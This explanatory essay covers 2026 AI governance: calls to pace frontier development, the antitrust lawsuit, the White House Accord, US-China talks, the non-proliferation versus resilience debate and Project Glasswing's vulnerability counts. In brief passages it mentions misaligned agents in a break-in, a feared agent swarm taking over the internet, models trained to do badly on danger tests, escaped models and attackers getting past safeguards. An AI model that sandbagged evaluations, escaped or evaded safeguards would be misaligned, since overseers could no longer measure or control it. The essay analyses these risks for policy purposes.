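On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

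OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said the company had helped with the wording. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's view that at some point AI may advance so fast that the world will need to pace it. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the statement, because nobody who signed it had to slow down.

On 12 September Amodei asked for a slowdown to begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in showed what badly aligned agents can do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

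Amodei also answers the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time gained by slowing down. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes that an extra year or two to study it, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

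His plan has three parts. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first part. Under the plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let the evaluators confirm it.

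Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but proposed no policy of his own. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a version of the idea within hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

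Critics focused on who would benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown could preserve a leader's position. The American Conservative adds that strict rules would hurt newcomers most, because they cannot afford the paperwork. These objections are good reasons to keep the companies from writing the terms, but they don't show that the danger is invented.

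### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits and harms to decide whether it is unreasonable, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including a plain agreement between competitors to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development this way, and that safety arguments would then be unlikely to save it.

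*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is an unhelpful precedent for agreements to slow down. Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

An essay in Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". But the more precisely rivals specify these terms, the more the pause resembles an agreement about when each will bring products to market, which is harder to defend in court. Vaguer terms reduce that legal risk but make the pause easier to break.

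Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by sharing safety research while each decides its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects partial protection, but Holland & Knight doubts it would cover a slowdown. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

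Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions worth less. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

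The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on executives' public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This argument gives other executives a reason not to ask whether a safety measure is legal. But praising an essay falls well short of agreeing to take a specific action, and the plaintiffs have no internal documents so far. Public reports up to early December mention no ruling.

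The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American companies antitrust protection in exchange for releasing open-weight models on a schedule. The companies could then cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. The institute thinks there is a narrow range of models that are strong enough to beat Chinese ones, are safe enough to publish and don't reveal too much about trade secrets. If it is right, the public would get some benefit from letting rivals cooperate. But the plan would help AI spread, since each scheduled release would add another capable model that could not be recalled. Companies that wanted to slow down together would also have a new obligation to keep publishing.

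### What an evaluator could check

If the law allowed a pact to slow down, the companies would have to choose what to limit. Holland & Knight discusses several possibilities, which differ in how easily an outsider could detect cheating.

| What the companies limit | How an evaluator could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Inspect chip and electricity records | Better algorithms get more out of the same chips |
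| Certain kinds of training run | Read the company's training logs | The evaluator has to know about every run |
| Use of AI to improve AI | Watch how staff use the company's own models | Almost all programming there now involves AI |
| Further work on a model that passes a danger level, until it meets safety standards | Test the model | A test can miss an ability, or a company can train a model to do badly on it |

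A limit on computing power is the easiest to check, because a large data centre is hard to hide, but it also loses effectiveness fastest. Amodei worries most about the use of AI to improve AI, which is probably the hardest to measure.

Embedded evaluators would help with all four, but companies would still have an incentive to hide things from them, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR lets employees withhold model designs. A pact between American companies would also leave out Chinese developers, who have not let in any such evaluators.

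### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. None of these measures requires a company to slow down. The vice president that day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

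By December the accord had produced a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on these dates:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into other systems unexpectedly |
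| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so the accord has the weakness of a regulatory market without the government licence.

Voluntary commitments could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that they can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A victim suing for negligence could point out that a developer had no external auditor when its competitors did. But a developer that had met an undemanding standard could use that to argue that it had been careful, a defence it would not have under strict liability.

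### Talks between the United States and China

American companies that slow down together can still lose ground to Chinese ones, so the last step of Amodei's plan involves governments. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that China keeps the word "AI".

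Before a further summit in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. An early warning about an escaped model could help the other country protect its networks, but it would not require either side to delay a release or give either a right to inspect the other's data centres.

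Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at the summit that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks and would not affect when a company in either country may release a model.

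## Preparing for spread instead of preventing it

Neither the White House Accord nor the talks with China would stop a dangerous capability from spreading, and open-weight models usually catch up with the best hosted ones within months. Some researchers want much stricter controls to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Others expect such controls to fail, and would use the months before a capability becomes common to protect its likely targets.

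### The case for non-proliferation

Governments have spent decades trying to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, a policy known as non-proliferation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the same policy for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

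They think a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but stay restricted if it helps attackers more and the harm could become catastrophic. They put two uses of AI in the restricted group. One is designing pathogens, because cures take longer to develop than new threats. The other is attacking power and water systems, whose operators may leave software unpatched for years because the equipment cannot stop running or the company that wrote the software has closed.

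Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control:

- **Chips.** Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, inspectors would visit data centres, and a chip could estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect unpublished weights well enough to stop terrorists and rogue employees, though not the best intelligence agencies. Countries would agree to ban the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.
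- **Hosted models.** Filters would block dangerous requests, while identity checks would let genuine virologists get help that strangers could not.

The history of weapons control gives this plan some support, since it shows that rivals can work together against a shared danger. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms while competing with both, and after the Soviet collapse it helped Russia secure loose uranium and chemical weapons.

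### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, answered the paper soon afterwards in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that terrorists might use AI to do enormous harm. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

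The number of chips needed to build a model of a given ability falls over time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and better chips and methods cut that number to a third each year. It would fall below the 750-chip limit in the American rule of November 2026 after about two and a half years, and to about 14 after six years. Model weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied.

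The comparison works better for the most advanced models at any given time, which need huge data centres that governments can find. Toner thinks chip controls could limit how many developers reach that level, and that chips that report their location might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. But these measures would not stop an attacker who needs only an older, cheaper model.

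### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they tell policymakers to "reject nonproliferation" and invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

One of their reasons is that a model often can't detect that a request is harmful. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password can ask one model to summarise the employee's public posts and another to write a friendly email. Each request looks innocent, so email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better here than refusals, whichever model the criminal used. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders will lose a tool while determined attackers train their own.

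Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that non-proliferation would have to become steadily more intrusive. A government that began by restricting chips would next have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps researchers' travel. A single breakthrough in cheap training could still make all these restrictions ineffective, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

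Kapoor and Narayanan cite as evidence fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that teenagers brought down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years. The history is less reassuring than they suggest, because it still took a skilled person to turn a fuzzer's discovery into an attack, and models such as Kimi K3 can sometimes do that too.

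Both writers accept that briefly restricting a new model may help, which brings them close to Toner's view. She calls the time between when a capability is foreseen and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by modestly delaying open releases and by forecasting capabilities earlier. She doesn't promise that this will be enough. For instance, someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

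### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to decide how to use that time in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy acts on the first two stages. They use "adaptation" to mean acting on the last three, assuming the capability will spread.

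The table uses their examples for cyberattacks and sorts measures that Toner suggests for biology into the same scheme.

| Type of measure | Purpose | Attack on a power grid | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make dangerous use harder or riskier | International agreements to find and prosecute attackers | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defend | Stop the use from causing the first harm | AI that finds and patches flaws | Stockpiles of protective equipment |
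| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals, and practised repair plans | Quick production of vaccines and treatments |

Someone also has to keep the measures up to date. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They recommend staged release because it allows more time for each round. They also say adaptation can preserve more of the benefits of open models, since a society that can cope with misuse has less reason to forbid publication.

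### When a delay is long enough to patch software

Suppose a developer gives defenders early access to a model that finds a new kind of software flaw. The defenders are safe from attackers with comparable open weights if

*time to confirm the flaw + time to write a patch + time to install it*

is shorter than the capability lag. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates for cyberattacks put that lag at four to seven months, or about 17 to 30 weeks.

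Some of the times in the next table come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Serious flaws that the model found took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to install the patch. The table rounds these periods to 13 weeks and six weeks. The other times are assumptions.

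| Software | Confirm | Write patch | Install | Total | Safe if the lag is 17 weeks? | Safe if the lag is 30 weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 week | 4 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source library with few volunteers | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 23 weeks | No | Yes |
| Control software at a water plant | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 52 weeks | 69 weeks | No | No |

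If the lag is 17 weeks, the library needs six more weeks. A short delay to open releases could provide them, and so could a forecast that let the volunteers start preparing six weeks earlier. The water plant would need another 39 weeks even with the longer lag, so its operator would do better to disconnect the controls from the internet or practise running the plant by hand.

The calculation also assumes that attackers can't misuse a hosted model in the meantime. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. An attacker who got past Fable's safeguards at release would have reached the library long before its users were ready.

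### What early access achieved

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. Its founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Organisations that owned the faulty code could fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

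Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
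| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports are trivial or mistaken. But by 2 November, defenders had had access to the model for almost seven months, the upper end of the measured lag, and seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch. Patched flaws also remain dangerous on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

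The shortage is mainly of people. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws Claude models had found by November. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* it promises to seek a pace each project can sustain before sending it many reports. At 23 patches a week, holding back comparable open weights for another 30 weeks would allow only about 690 more patches. Paying more people to check and repair code might achieve more than the delay.

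Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking for trust while withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but it means outsiders can't check most of the results yet. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found after nearly five months that the company's dashboard reported 421 patches while its detailed ledger listed 202 fixed flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about such flaws.

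He also found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. If the maintainers are right, early access removed less danger than the totals suggest, but the unpatched flaws are also less dangerous. None of these figures measures how many attacks the programme prevented.

### Why biology is different

Millions of computers can download a software patch the day a programmer finishes it, but a vaccine can take years to reach everyone, and the virus spreads in the meantime. If ten people are infected and the number doubles every week, more than 10,000 will be infected after ten weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many ordinary viruses still have no cure.

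A lag of a few months therefore achieves little unless preparation began years earlier. Toner suggests vaccines and drugs that work against many related viruses, better monitoring of outbreaks, and factories that can expand production quickly. She thought this work was already urgent because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

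Biology gives defenders one advantage. A hacker may need only a computer, while someone making a biological weapon needs materials, special equipment and laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. As Kapoor and Narayanan argue, governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without controlling any model. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite DNA screening as a useful precedent. But screening works best for known pathogens, and a customer might find a supplier that doesn't screen.

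The two sides could therefore agree on the first steps against biological weapons and still disagree about how long to restrict open weights. Suppose a country needs three years to build its defences, and open weights would otherwise arrive in six months. It would need every capable developer in the world to wait another two and a half years. Toner supports delays that give defenders time, but she thinks an indefinite ban would become ineffective and oppressive. Hendrycks and colleagues want a permanent rule against publishing models with expert virology skills, because nobody can withdraw the weights if the defences prove inadequate.

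### Harms that society cannot absorb

Resilience works best when a society can survive a few failures and learn from them, so it is much less adequate when a single successful attack could kill millions. If terrorists make 50 attempts and defences stop 99 per cent of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. If restrictions on dangerous models cut the number of attempts to five, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Even imperfect restrictions can therefore be valuable alongside good defences.

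Heavy spending doesn't guarantee good defences. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield despite large investment. Bernardi and colleagues, who favour adaptation, warn that some damage may become permanent before institutions can respond.

Advocates of resilience also face a funding problem. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's efforts so far as underwhelming. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and local authorities, whereas the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with one letter. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, but give no equivalent figure for AI.

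Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. That makes it easier for companies to accept, but it also leaves the externality in place. A developer earns money from an early release, while much of the cost falls on others, such as the hospital that has to replace its old software and the volunteer who has to repair a software library. Unless governments make developers pay for some of this work, developers will have as much reason to release early as before.
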